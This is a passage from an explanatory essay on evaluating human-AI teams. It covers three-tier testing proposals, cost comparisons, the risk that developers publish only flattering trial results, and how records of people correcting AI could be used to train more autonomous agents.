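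*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes advanced AI evaluation as having "virtually no established standards of best practice". Even the word "uplift" varies in meaning. RAND, a research institute, uses it for any improvement in people's performance, while the UK's AI Safety Institute uses it for the help AI might give someone who wants to do harm.

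### Getting developers to use team evaluations

Kulveit and colleagues propose three tiers of evaluation: solo benchmarks for basic ability, simulated users for quick work on collaboration, and tests with real people for systems that are close to release. They don't expect developers to test every version of a model with people.

Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a model. At the rates above, it would cost about $1.7 million to test every version with people in both team conditions, using one shared comparison group of people who work alone. Testing all 20 without people, at $1,765 each, and then only the best one with people would cost about $162,000, plus the cost of simulated users.

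However, the solo tests might eliminate the best assistant. In the earlier example, Model B was the better purchase but scored ten points lower than Model A when working alone. A developer could reduce this risk by using solo tests only to remove versions that lack basic skills, and by including a few randomly chosen lower-scoring versions in the tests with simulated users.

Kulveit and colleagues also ask developers to publish team results alongside solo scores when they release a model. Cost is a weaker excuse for the largest developers than for universities. At the prices Barber and Denain's interviewees gave, $127,000 would buy only about 60 to 640 training tasks. Kulveit and colleagues also propose shared testing platforms, which would matter more to academics.

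Developers already have some experience evaluating human-AI teams. Kulveit and colleagues observe that a test of whether AI could help someone build a biological weapon is one such evaluation. The same methods could measure whether AI helps a nurse or an accountant. But a developer that ran its own trials could publish only the trials with flattering results, as some companies did with Chatbot Arena. An independent organisation would therefore need to choose the participants and tasks, and announce in advance which results it would publish.

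Team evaluations could also speed up automation. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to publish detailed records of people working with AI, including sessions that went badly. These records would help researchers understand why some teams fail. They would also show where and how people corrected the AI, which is useful for training an AI that no longer needs those corrections.

Some researchers who build these tests intend such uses. Yi and colleagues present UpBench's feedback as training data for future agents. Hayati and colleagues released their recordings publicly and suggest that AI could learn from them what people do with its work. Luo and colleagues hope that CentaurEval will contribute to "truly autonomous coding agents" as well as to better collaboration.

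Training on these records of teamwork doesn't have to push people out. A developer could use them to teach an AI when to ask a question, or how to write a draft that is easier to check. Whether it does may depend on which score it wants to raise. If the main leaderboard still tests AI alone, developers will probably use the records to compete on that.

Evaluators could keep some tasks and transcripts secret, publish summaries of the rest, and forbid their use for training. They could also ask participants for separate permission, and pay them extra, before letting anyone train on their work. These measures would protect the test better than jobs. A ban is hard to enforce, and a developer that trains on its users' conversations already has far more examples of people correcting AI than any evaluation could supply.
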